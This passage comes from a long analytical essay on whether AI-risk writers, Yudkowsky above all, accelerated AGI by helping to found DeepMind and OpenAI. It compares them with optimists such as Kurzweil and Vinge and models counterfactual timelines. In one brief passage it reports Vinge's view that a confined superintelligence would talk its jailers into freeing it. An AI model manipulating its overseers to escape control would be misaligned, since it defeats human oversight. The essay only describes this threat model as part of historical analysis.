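An example with invented numbers shows how much we have to assume to make the comparison. Suppose DeepMind brought AGI forward by one year and OpenAI by three, and neither company would have existed without Yudkowsky. Without him, AGI would arrive four years later. Without Altman, if he was equally indispensable to OpenAI, it would arrive three years later, so Yudkowsky would have accelerated AGI more.

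But even in the most generous case for Yudkowsky, Demis Hassabis made as much difference as he did. Without Hassabis there would have been no DeepMind, and if Daniel Kokotajlo is right that distrust of Hassabis was the reason for starting OpenAI, there would have been no OpenAI either. A less generous case gives DeepMind an even chance of finding another backer in time without Yudkowsky, and OpenAI's founders an even chance of going ahead without his influence. Removing him then loses both companies half the time, a four-year delay, and only OpenAI a quarter of the time, a three-year delay. The average delay is 2.75 years (½ × 4 + ¼ × 3), which is still large but puts him behind both Altman and Hassabis.

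### Altman as a witness

Altman was one of the people who decided to start OpenAI, so he is an excellent witness to that decision. However, he was writing more than seven years later. He did not say which text persuaded the founders or which of them it persuaded, and his post ends in "etc."

Altman was an outsider to DeepMind and was repeating what he had heard. The people in a position to know what Yudkowsky did for the company in 2010 were its founders and Peter Thiel, its first major investor. Altman's account seems to have been right, since Yudkowsky himself accepts the main fact.

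Altman also had reasons to make the statement. By February 2023 OpenAI was the most talked-about AI company in the world, and Yudkowsky was the best-known person arguing that such companies would end in disaster. If Yudkowsky had helped to start OpenAI, his criticism would look inconsistent, or at least late. The story also made OpenAI look good, because it presented the company as the work of people who took the dangers seriously from the beginning. These motives don't make the statement false, but they mean Altman lost nothing by exaggerating, and "more than anyone" is the part where exaggeration is easiest and hardest to detect.

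Three later sources repeat the claim about OpenAI's founding, but they are not independent evidence because all three rely on Altman's tweet. The New York Times profile of Yudkowsky from September 2025, which the Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted as *DoomsdAI*, says that his influence on the industry is undeniable and quotes Altman's statement that he was "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Alton's Spectator article and Yudkowsky's own book quote the same words.

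### What Yudkowsky accepts

In a short passage on MIRI's history in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) write that the institute had some effects which they "now regard with ambivalence or regret". Their first example, which they state as fact, is that they introduced Hassabis and Legg to their first major funder at a conference MIRI organised. For the second, they report only that Altman "once claimed" Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. They neither confirm nor dispute this claim, and Yudkowsky is badly placed to do either, since he was not one of the people deciding.

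"Ambivalence" is a surprisingly mild word for authors who expect superintelligence to kill everyone. They may be ambivalent because a world without DeepMind and OpenAI might have been no safer. Some people in Yudkowsky's circles have argued that financial firms or large technology companies with no interest in the danger would have led the field instead, and that founders who had at least heard the warnings were preferable. The book does not say which parts its authors regret and which leave them ambivalent.

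Yudkowsky has been much blunter about OpenAI itself. On The Ezra Klein Show in October 2025, he said the day the company launched was when he realised humanity "probably wasn't going to survive this", according to Big Think. In early 2023 he had told a podcast that he cried alone late at night after OpenAI's creation and remembered thinking, "We will not rise above", according to the article that digitalwalaindia reposted. In the New York Times profile he called OpenAI's management "noticeably worse than the pack".

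These remarks show that Yudkowsky neither encouraged the founders nor welcomed what they did, but they don't show whether the founders would have done it without him.

### The person and the warnings

Altman's statement is about Yudkowsky himself rather than the effect of warnings on AGI. Warning people was only one of at least three things Yudkowsky did that could have brought AGI closer.

Yudkowsky began as an enthusiast for AI. The Last Invention's *The AI Doomers* (2025), a podcast episode whose guests include Keach Hagey and the AI safety campaigner Connor Leahy, traces him back to the Extropians, a group of libertarian futurists whose email list he joined at about fifteen. Legg and Nick Bostrom were also on the list. One speaker on the podcast calls Yudkowsky "the original accelerationist". The episode also plays talks from the 2000s in which he told audiences that in a hundred million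 years nobody would care who had won the World Series, but people would remember the first AI. Torres points out that SL4, a mailing list Yudkowsky set up in 2001, included "strategies to accelerate the Singularity" among its stated topics. Legg contributed to that list too. Anyone Yudkowsky won over in this way was responding to encouragement rather than a warning.

Yudkowsky also introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel, which is the best-documented item in Altman's statement. But a conference organiser with no opinion about superintelligence could have made the same introduction. It supports the acceleration claim only if warnings helped draw Thiel or the founders to the conference, or helped make Thiel willing to invest. If Hagey is right that Yudkowsky deeply influenced Thiel's early AI investments, that would supply part of the link.

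The warnings had their clearest effect on Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Torres reports that Yudkowsky's blog posts convinced Tallinn that AGI could threaten humanity's existence. Tallinn went on to invest in two of the companies in the race to build it. He invested in DeepMind in 2011, and in 2021 he led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic, contributing $25 million himself. He also helped found the Future of Life Institute, which raises alarm about AGI, in 2014, and in 2023 he signed its open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Torres does not show that either company would have been short of money without Tallinn's investment.

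### The case that the warners did it

Torres, a philosopher who studies the history of ideas about human extinction, makes the most sweeping case, arguing that "doomers" have done more to accelerate AGI than the people who openly call for acceleration. They wrote the papers, books and blog posts that made AGI a topic of discussion. They also organised the conferences, supplied early money and in several cases founded the companies. In Torres's account, many of them believed someone would eventually build AGI and concluded that it had better be careful, clever people like themselves. Torres thinks there would probably be no AGI race today without the doomers.

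Much of this is well documented, but the argument relies partly on a broad definition of "doomer". Torres counts Altman, Legg, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's co-founder, as people with doomer concerns because each has said that AGI might destroy humanity. Under that definition, it is almost automatically true that doomers founded the companies. The acceleration claim also requires that fear, or the arguments behind it, moved these founders to build AGI. Someone who already wanted to build it could have come across the warnings, found them plausible and carried on. Legg is again hard to classify. He called AGI his "number 1 risk for this century" in 2011, a year after he helped to found DeepMind. He may have held that opinion earlier, given how long he had been reading Yudkowsky, but the quotation is too late to establish this.

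Transformer writes that the warnings proved "not just alarming, but intoxicating". Besides Brockman, it names Amodei as an early follower of the rationalist and effective altruist movements, which Yudkowsky helped to create. Rationalists try to improve their reasoning and decisions, and effective altruists try to do good as efficiently as they can. Both groups have worried about AI for longer than almost anyone else. The New York Times profile says its author regularly meets employees of leading AI companies who say, rather sheepishly, that they chose their careers after reading *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel of more than 600,000 words that Yudkowsky began in 2010.

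These employees are better evidence of recruitment than any founder's tweet, because there are many of them and they have nothing obvious to gain. But their testimony has limits. Yudkowsky wrote the novel to teach people how to reason, and some of its readers must have gone to MIRI or into safety research at the same companies. By the time most of them were looking for jobs, AI companies also paid very well.

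Before Altman's 2023 statement, people inside the movement already suspected that warnings had sped up AGI. In 2021 Alexander Berger, then joint head of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, gave an interview to 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers organisation. He said the physicist Michael Nielsen thought that one of the biggest effects of the movement's concern about AI was that it led to the creation of DeepMind and OpenAI and sped up the whole field. Berger did not say that Nielsen was right, or that the result was clearly bad. Neither man could have got the idea from Altman's tweet, which came later, so this account is more independent than most of those that followed the tweet.

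The LessWrong post proposes a way that warnings could keep drawing people into AI after the companies were founded. Its title refers to *Toxoplasma*, a parasite that passes back and forth between cats and rodents. The author suggests that AI progress and talk of doom spread each other in a similar way. Talented engineers who hear that AI might end the world may find the problem irresistible, or decide that a race is on and join it. Investors who hear that a technology is powerful enough to kill everyone may see an opportunity. Each advance then makes the warnings seem more relevant. The author notes that Yudkowsky got a TIME article and a TED talk only after AI had improved dramatically.

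The author lists seven pieces of evidence but is not fully confident that they are enough. Only three suggest that warnings sped up progress. One is Altman's statement, and the other two describe what engineers and investors "might decide", without an example of anyone who did. The evidence for the reverse is better, because progress in AI clearly gave the warnings a larger audience.

Some people who replied accepted the history but rejected the blame. One commenter objected that nobody can hold Einstein's 1905 paper on relativity responsible for Hiroshima. The comparison works for Good or Bostrom as theorists, who could hardly have foreseen which companies would follow, but less well for someone who also ran the conferences. The commenter doubted that one could blame even the 1939 letter urging President Roosevelt to take an interest in atomic weapons, at least without asking what would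 have happened otherwise. That letter is the closer parallel, because it was a warning about a rival's bomb that encouraged a government to build its own.

Another commenter asked what a person who sees a danger is supposed to do if describing it makes people want to build the thing. On this view, keeping quiet would only delay them a little and leave nobody prepared, so a warning is worthwhile if it produces enough caution to outweigh the acceleration. It is hard to say whether Yudkowsky's warnings did. The New York Times profile concludes that nothing his followers did, at MIRI or inside the companies, slowed progress, but it does not consider whether they made the systems any safer.

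The commenters were more willing to believe that warnings had influenced the founding of the companies than that they were still having much effect. One doubted the story implied by Altman's tweet but thought Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had played some part in OpenAI's founding. Several added that the effect had since become small, because AGI is now a respectable goal and profit, power and status are enough to draw people in. One wrote that, even if Altman was right about Yudkowsky's role, it was not clear that progress would have been much different without OpenAI.

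## The view that optimists, not risk writers, spread the promise of AGI

The novelist Vernor Vinge, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and the futurists who called themselves Extropians all told people that machine superintelligence could arrive within their lifetimes, and most of them said it would be wonderful. Altman credited Yudkowsky with getting builders interested in AGI, but this group had been making that case for longer and to much larger audiences. If the builders got their ambition from these optimists, the warnings may have done little to draw them in.

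Hope is also a simpler motive than a misread warning, because a reader of Kurzweil only has to agree with him.

### Vinge's hope and dread

Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* in March 1993 at a symposium co-sponsored by a NASA research centre, and the magazine *Whole Earth Review* printed a version that winter. His audience therefore included engineers as well as science-fiction fans. He expected people to have the means of creating superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it appeared before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come from a computer or large network that "wakes up", from very close links between people and computers, or from biology.

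Some of what he described was extremely attractive. He imagined a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's abilities. It could grant every safe wish and still have 99.9 per cent of its time free. In the best case, humans would become their own successors and live for as long as the universe could support them.

Vinge also expressed a good deal of dread in the same essay. He thought human extinction was possible and might not be the most frightening outcome, because superhuman minds might use minds like ours as components. He did not believe anyone could keep such a mind locked up, because a prisoner that thought a million times faster than its jailers would eventually give them "helpful advice" that happened to set it free. He wrote that despite his optimism, he sometimes thought he would be more comfortable if these events were a thousand years away instead of twenty.

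Vinge gave readers who feared the singularity little reason to hold back from building it. He argued that if it was possible, it would happen even if every government understood and feared the threat. In his view, automation brings such large economic, military and even artistic advantages that a country which banned it would only ensure that someone else got it first. He had hoped that "intelligence amplification", or using computers to make people cleverer, would be a safer route, but concluded only that it might give people more options. One of his informal reviewers had pointed out that amplified individuals would form a rather sinister elite.

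Vinge therefore counts only partly as an optimist. A website of Kurzweil's writings reprints Vinge's 1993 essay as *What is the Singularity?*, with an introduction that quotes Vinge's prediction that "the human era will be ended".

### The Extropians, Kurzweil and Goertzel

The Extropians, whose email list Yudkowsky, Legg and Bostrom all joined, hoped that technology would abolish ageing, raise human intelligence and take people into space. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated Vinge's ideas on the list for two weeks, and both Vinge and Yudkowsky took part. Hal Finney asked whether humans could understand posthumans. Few people read such discussions, but some of those who did later became very influential.

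Kurzweil had the mass audience. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he predicted that by about 2019 a thousand-dollar computer would have the processing power of a human brain. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which became a bestseller, put the singularity at around 2045. He got these dates by extrapolating the exponential growth of computing and other technologies. They were useful to founders because they suggested roughly when the hardware would be ready.

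Kurzweil was so closely identified with the subject that a journalist who interviewed Yudkowsky for an online programme in 2008 assumed he was Kurzweil's disciple. The journalist later admitted in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that the interview had not gone well. On his website, Yudkowsky writes that the singularity he works on "has little to do with Moore's Law", the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. He is interested instead in a machine that can rewrite itself.

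Kurzweil's optimism also produced one of the best-known warnings. Bill Joy, the former chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, wrote "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in 2000 after Kurzweil gave him part of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* before its publication. Joy believed the forecasts, found them terrifying, and proposed that people give up the most dangerous research.

Goertzel tried to build AGI himself. His company Webmind employed Legg before it failed in 2001. Legg later suggested "artificial general intelligence" as the title for a book that Goertzel was editing. Goertzel's next company, Novamente, spent years writing software for a general-purpose AI. He reached far fewer people than Kurzweil did, but they were mostly researchers and programmers who could work on AGI.

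In 2007 Goertzel became director of research at the Singularity Institute. According to Timelines Wiki, he founded OpenCog, an open-source AGI project, the following year with a grant from the institute and a large body of code from Novamente. A Google programme paid eleven interns to work on it that summer. The institute, now known for its warnings, was funding an attempt to build AGI. This probably had little effect on the technology, because today's leading systems came out of neural-network research and draw little on OpenCog.

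Goertzel is the best example of a builder motivated by optimism rather than by the warnings. He stepped down in 2010 and that year explained his disagreement with his former colleagues in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. He accepted that AGI might threaten humanity's existence, but he rejected their much stronger belief, which he called the "Scary Idea", that an AGI would very probably destroy humanity unless its builders had first proved it safe. He complained that he had never found a clear logical argument for this belief, though he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject.

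### Yudkowsky before he changed his mind

These authors can't be divided cleanly into optimists and risk writers, because Yudkowsky was an extreme case of both. *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), a message he sent to the Extropian list at seventeen, announced a web page with an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

A year later he had an argument for it, which he reconstructed and took apart in Yudkowsky's *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008). Suppose that life has a meaning with probability p, and that an action is then worth V. If life has no meaning, every action is worth zero. The expected value of the action is

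p × V + (1 − p) × 0 = pV.

If life is meaningless, every action has zero value, so that possibility never affects which action is best. One can therefore act as though life has a meaning. Since philosophers have failed to discover what that meaning is, people should build a superintelligence to find out.

The argument also addressed the fear that the machine would kill everybody. If it did, either killing everybody was right and there was nothing to object to, or nothing was right or wrong and so building the machine was not wrong either. Yudkowsky later thought the argument contained more errors than he could count. One was assuming that any mind that worked out what it ought to do would necessarily do it. A machine could understand human morality perfectly well without being motivated to follow it.

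In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) proposed developing a self-improving "seed AI" by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He thought the job was too large for one team, so volunteers would write the core software in the open, as they had written the Linux operating system. Companies would adopt it because it made programming cheaper, and the companies' profits would pay for better versions. He also wanted a non-profit institute, and expected Silicon Valley millionaires to eventually provide most of its funding.

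His publicity plan was just as explicit. He wanted "rich Singularitarians in Silicon Valley", programmers who believed in seed AI, chief executives attracted by "the sparkle", and no interference from politicians. If governments tried to regulate AI development, he wanted his supporters to oppose or evade the rules and, if necessary, move the project to Australia or China. Probably no one else in this history came closer to setting out to accelerate AGI.

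Even so, he was hurrying partly out of fear. He argued for speed by warning that molecular nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity, and he thought a superintelligence could prevent this if it arrived first. *SITE* (Yudkowsky, 2000), the message that announced the plan to the Extropians on New Year's Day, listed the length of each part. The longest, at 28 kilobytes, covered what to do if nanotechnology came first. None of the headings mentioned that the AI itself might do harm.

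### When he changed his mind

Yudkowsky and the Atkinses founded the Singularity Institute that July. Within a year Yudkowsky was writing about the danger from AI, though he was as eager to build it as before. In an April 2001 notice, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, he reported that the institute was beginning to promote "Friendly AI", meaning AI with benevolent goals, to other AI projects. He described the institute's long-term purpose as bringing about the singularity directly. In June, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) proposed a design for a Friendly AI.

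He later recalled that Friendly AI had started as a contingency plan, in case life turned out to have no meaning for a superintelligence to discover. At the time, he still planned to start programming as soon as the institute had enough money.

Yudkowsky dates the complete change in his thinking to late 2002, when he was twenty-three. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he describes looking back at his 1997 proposals and seeing what they would have done if anyone had carried them out. He had known in principle that the project could fail, but it had never felt like a real possibility. Now he saw that "Nature was allowed to kill me", however good his arguments for going ahead. He concluded that he had to stop and say "I'm not ready", which was embarrassing in a field where people gained status by having code or at least a start-up.

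Yudkowsky gave this account six years after the event, and warned readers that memory is unreliable and that he found his old writings too painful to reread. But other evidence roughly supports the date. He has told readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name, and called 2002 and 2003 "iffy". In 2003 the institute cancelled Flare, a programming language it was developing to help create a superhuman AI.

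In 2002 he stopped believing that he was ready to build AI, but the institute kept that aim. In its tax filings from 2000 to 2006, the institute described its purpose as creating "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". From 2007 to 2009 the stated purpose was to develop safe AGI and a community of researchers working on it. In 2013 the institute still reserved the option of building a superintelligence itself "as necessary".

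The essays that later made Yudkowsky famous as a risk writer also began as a way to find builders. In April 2003 he told the SL4 mailing list that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers", and that he hoped to attract them with a book about rationality. That plan became the Sequences, the long series of blog posts on clear thinking that he completed in 2009. For about a decade, between his early enthusiasm and his present demand for a halt, he told people that somebody should build superintelligence, but only after learning how to make it safe.

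### Thiel's account

Thiel remembers the institute as a group of enthusiasts who became fearful. In a talk at the Oxford Union, transcribed in the blog post *Peter Thiel’s second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023), he said that it had "pushed a sort of accelerationist utopian technology". By 2015, when he was back in touch with people there, they no longer seemed to be pushing AI as fast, and he described the group as having become an "escapist Burning Man camp". He thought its members had moved from transhumanism, the hope of improving human beings through technology, to something Luddite. Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" post of April 2022 confirmed his suspicion.

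By September 2025 Thiel had gone further, telling an audience that the Antichrist of the twenty-first century would be a Luddite who wanted to stop all science, "someone like Greta [Thunberg, the climate campaigner] or Eliezer", according to Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer*, which relies on recordings that the Washington Post obtained.

If Thiel is right about what he was paying for, his funding is evidence that optimists spread the promise of AGI. But the dates don't quite fit his account. He began funding the institute in 2005, about three years after Yudkowsky had decided he was not ready to build. In the same Oxford talk, Thiel recalled people saying around 2003 that a machine as intelligent as a human would be "kind of dangerous" and that they would have to work hard to make it friendly. He had heard the warning, but he treated it as a detail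 and thought AGI would probably turn out well.

A September 2007 interview is better evidence, because Thiel gave it while he was still a supporter. In Reason's *'Technology Is at the Center'*, he dismissed Joy's proposal to give up dangerous research as "not even wrong". He argued that if virtuous people abandoned these technologies, evil people would develop them, and that the best course was to "hit the accelerator really hard". Yet the interviewer described the institute's chief goal as making sure AI would be friendly. Thiel was the accelerationist in 2007, and he may later have remembered his own opinions as the institute's.

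He also told the magazine that a singularity was possible, though he was not predicting one, and that it might come from biotechnology or nanotechnology instead of computers. He supported the institute because it had "really smart people working on an important problem" with a horizon of decades. That was too long for companies, and the work was too odd for governments and universities. Neither Kurzweil's timetable nor Yudkowsky's fears seem to have been decisive. According to Timelines Wiki, he kept giving until 2015, the year he says he noticed the change of mood.

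### The Summits

The Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference, brought these people together. Gizmodo quotes Hagey's account that Thiel and Yudkowsky's institute created it with Kurzweil. The first took place at Stanford in May 2006, a few months after Thiel matched $100,000 of donations and joined the institute's board of advisers. The summit then ran every year until 2012, in the San Francisco Bay Area or New York. It drew futurists, AI researchers, transhumanists and science-fiction writers.

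The evening before the 2007 Summit, about a hundred people from the technology world gathered at Thiel's house in San Francisco. It would have been hard to tell whether hope or fear had brought each guest. Thiel wanted to speed technology up, the institute's founder wanted to make AI safe before anyone built it, and its director of research was about to start an AGI project.

DeepMind's founders met Thiel through the 2010 Summit, and credit for that meeting is hard to divide between the optimists and the risk writers. If Kurzweil's fame drew the audience and Yudkowsky's institute made the introduction, the meeting may have needed both. In that case, showing that one side's contribution was essential would not show that the other's was small.

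In December 2012 the institute sold the Summit to Singularity University, which Kurzweil had co-founded. A supporter of the institute welcomed the sale, saying the event had "always" been off-topic for the institute. Singularity University did not continue the conference in its old form.

### Why Yudkowsky and not Kurzweil?

Zack Davis, who joined Yudkowsky's circle in 2008, makes the most direct challenge to the view that optimists spread the promise of AGI. In August 2025 he wrote to Cade Metz, a New York Times reporter working on a book about the ideology behind DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Metz had been comparing belief in the singularity to religion. Davis asked why Metz was then writing about Yudkowsky and not Kurzweil, whose work, Davis said, fits the comparison much better but "didn't catch on in the same way".

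Davis thought Yudkowsky appealed to people in Silicon Valley because they already spoke the language of science and technology and found his writing on probability and evidence credible in a way that visions of immortality were not. He did not think Yudkowsky was more charismatic. At seventeen, Davis had written in his diary that dreams of a "technotopia" resembled religious stories of salvation but were more plausible. He now regards this as an educated person's normal first reaction to Kurzweil. In his view, Yudkowsky had to teach people how to reason before they would take the argument about AI seriously.

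This is a good explanation of why a smaller audience might have mattered more. Yudkowsky asked readers to check each step and attach probabilities to their beliefs, and engineers enjoy doing both. Metz replied politely that Davis had explained his position well and that other positions were worth representing too. When they met in October, Metz objected that many people who read the Sequences find them "almost mystical in places". Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher who was there, agreed that the Sequences contain mystical things. Davis answered, fairly, that anyone can check whether a text appeals to experiments and reasoning or to divine revelation.

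Davis's evidence that Kurzweil failed to catch on is weaker. He pointed out that nobody has heard of the Singularity Summit since Singularity University bought it, but an organisation can neglect a conference while its founder remains influential. In the same month as the sale, Google hired Kurzweil to work on machine learning.

Davis also showed, at most, that Yudkowsky was more persuasive per reader, whereas the acceleration claim depends on the total number of builders each writer produced. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a million people read Kurzweil and ten became builders because of him, while ten thousand read Yudkowsky closely and five became builders. Yudkowsky would look fifty times as persuasive per reader, but Kurzweil would still have produced twice as many builders. Some of Yudkowsky's five might also have read Kurzweil first, and people who work through hundreds of essays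 on reasoning and AI were probably already interested in the subject.

Michael Vassar, who ran the Singularity Institute from 2009 to 2012, offered a less flattering explanation at the October meeting. He said Kurzweil used to be "the big name" and made predictions that sounded implausible but have since been "incredibly vindicated". Yudkowsky, he said, was "this weirdo" and is now the big name without a similar record. Vassar speculated that "the beta on doomerism is greater than the alpha on correct prediction". In finance, alpha is what an investor earns through skill, and beta measures how strongly an investment moves with the market. Vassar meant that Yudkowsky's reputation had risen with the demand for apocalyptic warnings.

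If Vassar is right, fame in 2025 is a poor guide to influence in 2010. Because Yudkowsky is the famous one now, people looking back will tend to overstate his early role and forget how many founders grew up with Kurzweil's books. But Vassar was explaining only public reputation, and Yudkowsky may already have persuaded a few important people while he was still obscure.

### Sorting the influences by date

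One way to test the two accounts is to take each documented influence and ask what its author wanted at the time.

| Influence | Date | What its author wanted then |
|---|---|---|
| Goertzel employs Legg at Webmind | About 2000 | To build AGI |
| Legg hears Yudkowsky speak | 2000 | To reach the singularity as fast as possible |
| Thiel starts funding the Singularity Institute | 2005 | To build AI once it could be made friendly |
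| The Summits bring founders and investors together | 2006–2012 | Speed for some speakers, safety first for others |
| Yudkowsky's blog posts persuade Tallinn that AGI could threaten humanity | Before he invested in DeepMind in 2011 | To solve safety before building |
| Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel draws future employees of AI companies | From 2010 | To teach reasoning, with safety in the background |
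| Yudkowsky influences the decision to start OpenAI, according to Altman | By 2015 | Unclear, because Altman named no text |

The optimists influenced Legg more than the risk writers did. He worked for one optimist, and Yudkowsky was also an optimist when Legg heard him in 2000. Tallinn is the clearest example of the risk writers' influence, and he has no similar connection to Kurzweil.

The dates are little help in determining whether optimists or risk writers drew OpenAI's founders to AGI. Brockman read Yudkowsky when young, but he could have read the enthusiastic writing from 2000 or the worried blog posts from 2008. The founders could also have read *The Singularity Is Near*, which had been out for ten years when they started OpenAI.

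Before 2015, none of the people in the table publicly demanded that nobody build AGI. The warnings of that period came from people who wanted someone to build it properly, so a founder who promised to be careful could feel that he was following their advice. But he would have been ignoring the most important part, which was to solve safety first. Legg, who helped found DeepMind in 2010, objected to that part in a comment under Yudkowsky's 2008 essay. He argued that making AI friendly would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so anyone who insisted on solving safety first was unlikely to be the first to build it.

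## The view that AGI would have been pursued anyway

A commenter on *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities?* wrote that AGI, if it is possible, "will happen sooner or later due to market forces". Hardly anyone in this dispute denies that, but "sooner or later" could cover several decades. People who think the warnings changed little make the more specific claim that AGI would have come at nearly the same time without the warnings. They can accept that Yudkowsky mattered to both DeepMind and OpenAI, because someone can be indispensable to a company and still barely affect when AGI arrives.

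### A field that always wanted AGI

The researchers who gave AI its name were already aiming at what people now call AGI. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues proposed that ten men spend two months working out how machines could use language, form concepts, solve problems that then required humans, and "improve themselves". They assumed that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Their topics included networks of artificial neurons. They thought a truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself, an idea on which Good based his argument ten years later, but they did not mention any danger.

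The Dartmouth proposal shows that people could conceive of AGI without reading warnings about it, but it is poor evidence that anyone would have funded it in 2010. McCarthy and colleagues hoped for a significant advance in one summer and thought the main obstacle was writing the programs rather than computing power. Both judgements were too optimistic, and many later researchers settled for narrower problems.

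Larry Page, a founder of Google, had the ambition and soon had the money. His father was a professor of computer science and AI, according to the American Academy of Achievement's *Larry Page*. In an October 2000 interview quoted by Fortune (2025), Page said that AI "would be the ultimate version of Google". *Artificial Intelligence*, from a book about Google, reports that he told a Stanford audience in May 2002 that Google would fulfil its mission only when its search engine was "AI-complete", computer scientists' term for a problem as hard as building human-level intelligence.

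Page made the first of these statements when Yudkowsky's institute was three months old and still wanted to build superintelligence as fast as possible. Page might have been reading Kurzweil, but growing up with an AI professor is enough to explain the statement. Still, founders make grand claims about their products, and a search engine that understands every question is a less ambitious goal than a machine that can do every job.

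In 2011 Google started Google Brain, a project to train large neural networks on the company's own data and computers. Parts of it went into speech recognition on Android phones, so the research had a commercial use almost immediately. Andrew Ng, who helped start the project, did not come to AI through writers who warned about its risks. In 2015 he compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

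### Why neural networks began to work

The turning point for neural networks was AlexNet's success at recognising images in 2012. Its creators used a training method from the 1980s. They succeeded where earlier researchers had struggled largely because they had more than a million labelled photographs and could do the arithmetic on graphics chips, which Nvidia had developed for video games and sold to gamers. Essays about superintelligence played no part in producing the photographs or the chips.

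Researchers then found that they could predict how much a network would improve with more data. A typical formula is

ε(m) ≈ αm^β,

where m is the number of training examples, ε is the error, α is a constant and β is a negative number. If β is −0.5, as some theories predict, four times as much data halves the error. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) measured such curves, and the way the size of the model has to grow with the data, across several kinds of task. A company that has a curve like this can estimate what it will gain by spending more, which makes a large investment much easier to justify.

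That study came from Baidu, the Chinese search company, about two years before OpenAI published its better-known work on the subject. A company with no connection to MIRI had therefore found part of the case for building bigger models. Baidu's and OpenAI's work was not completely separate, though, because the Baidu study cites an earlier speech-recognition paper co-written by Dario Amodei, who worked at Baidu before he joined OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic.

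Today's language models have similarly mixed origins. In a discussion under Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), one participant pointed out that ordinary researchers working on language at Google introduced the transformer, the network design behind these models, and that Alec Radford of OpenAI introduced generative pre-training, in which a model learns by predicting text, in work that had "no relationship to alignment". This describes Radford's motives, but he did the work at OpenAI, which might not have existed without the warnings. Perhaps he would have done it at Google a few months later, or perhaps no manager there would have given him the computers.

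### Causing a company and moving a date

The missing step is to ask who would have filled the gap. Suppose that the warnings caused a company to start three years early, and that the company then made one advance that AGI requires. If nobody else would have made that advance in the meantime, it came three years early too. If there is a chance p that a rival would have made it just as early, the expected gain is

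(1 − p) × 3 years.

With p at 60 per cent, the expected gain is 1.2 years. All the numbers here are invented, and p is the hardest to estimate. One might get 60 per cent by imagining five possible rivals, each with a one-in-six chance of making the advance, because 1 − (5/6)⁵ is about 0.6. But that assumes the rivals decide independently. If all five would have stayed away for the same reason, such as a fear of looking like cranks, they are no more likely to produce the advance than one rival would be. The chance then falls to one in six, and the expected gain rises to 2.5 years. This is why Altman's recollection that AGI was far outside the mainstream in 2014 matters, even though he exaggerated how empty the field was.

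Some evidence suggests that obvious ideas can go unused. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture, gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. A small group of people around the text game AI Dungeon knew the technique for a few years before it became widely known. AI companies then began training models to reason in this way, and the models improved significantly. Conjecture argues that with so few researchers at the forefront, and so little commercial pressure before ChatGPT, no one could assume that a rival would soon have made the same discovery. Technologies that work can also stall for other reasons, as when several rich countries nearly stopped building nuclear power stations for decades.

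Even when a company brings an advance forward, it may not bring AGI forward by as much. One forum writer compared two deliberately oversimplified worlds. In the first, AGI arrives when computing becomes cheap enough, so an early company lets people see the systems that precede AGI sooner but doesn't change when AGI arrives. In the second, people have to find a series of ideas one after another to reach AGI, so finding any of them early brings everything after it forward. The writer thought the real world was closer to the second.

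Another forum commenter thought it was closer to the first. The commenter had experimented with AI as a hobby before turning to safety research, and expected that someone similar would have noticed what cheap gaming hardware could do. Progress would have been faster after a later start, because better chips would already have existed. The commenter guessed that even if the warnings had given AGI research a ten-year head start, AGI would have arrived less than four years later without them. If latecomers always recover 60 per cent of a delay, the fourteen months in the example shrink to about six.

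If nobody had given a warning, there might also have been less restraint. The commenter who compared Yudkowsky with Einstein made this point about the 1939 letter to Roosevelt. Without the letter and the military project that followed, the commenter suggested, Leo Szilard and Edward Teller might not have stopped Enrico Fermi from publishing his work on graphite reactors. German physicists had wrongly dismissed graphite, so they could have learned a great deal from it.

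### When one company sets off others

So far the example has treated rivals as people who might have done the company's work. But a successful company can also bring rivals into the field. Suppose that after the company's advance, AGI would take another ten years at an ordinary pace, but only eight if several firms were racing.

If anyone's success would have started the race, the race follows the advance in both histories, and the expected gain is still 1.2 years. But if only this company would have publicised the advance enough to start a race, and everyone else would have used it quietly, the race saves another two years whether or not a rival would have made the advance in time. This brings the total to 3.2 years.

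| Chance that a rival would have made the advance as early | AGI comes earlier by, if a race would have followed anyway | AGI comes earlier by, if only this company would have started a race |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 years | 5 years |
| 60% | 1.2 years | 3.2 years |
| 90% | 0.3 years | 2.3 years |

A rival that is almost certain to step in removes nearly all the effect in the middle column but only a little over half of the effect in the last column. Showing that a company made little difference requires showing both that someone else could have built the same system and that this other builder would probably have alarmed or excited the rest of the industry as much.

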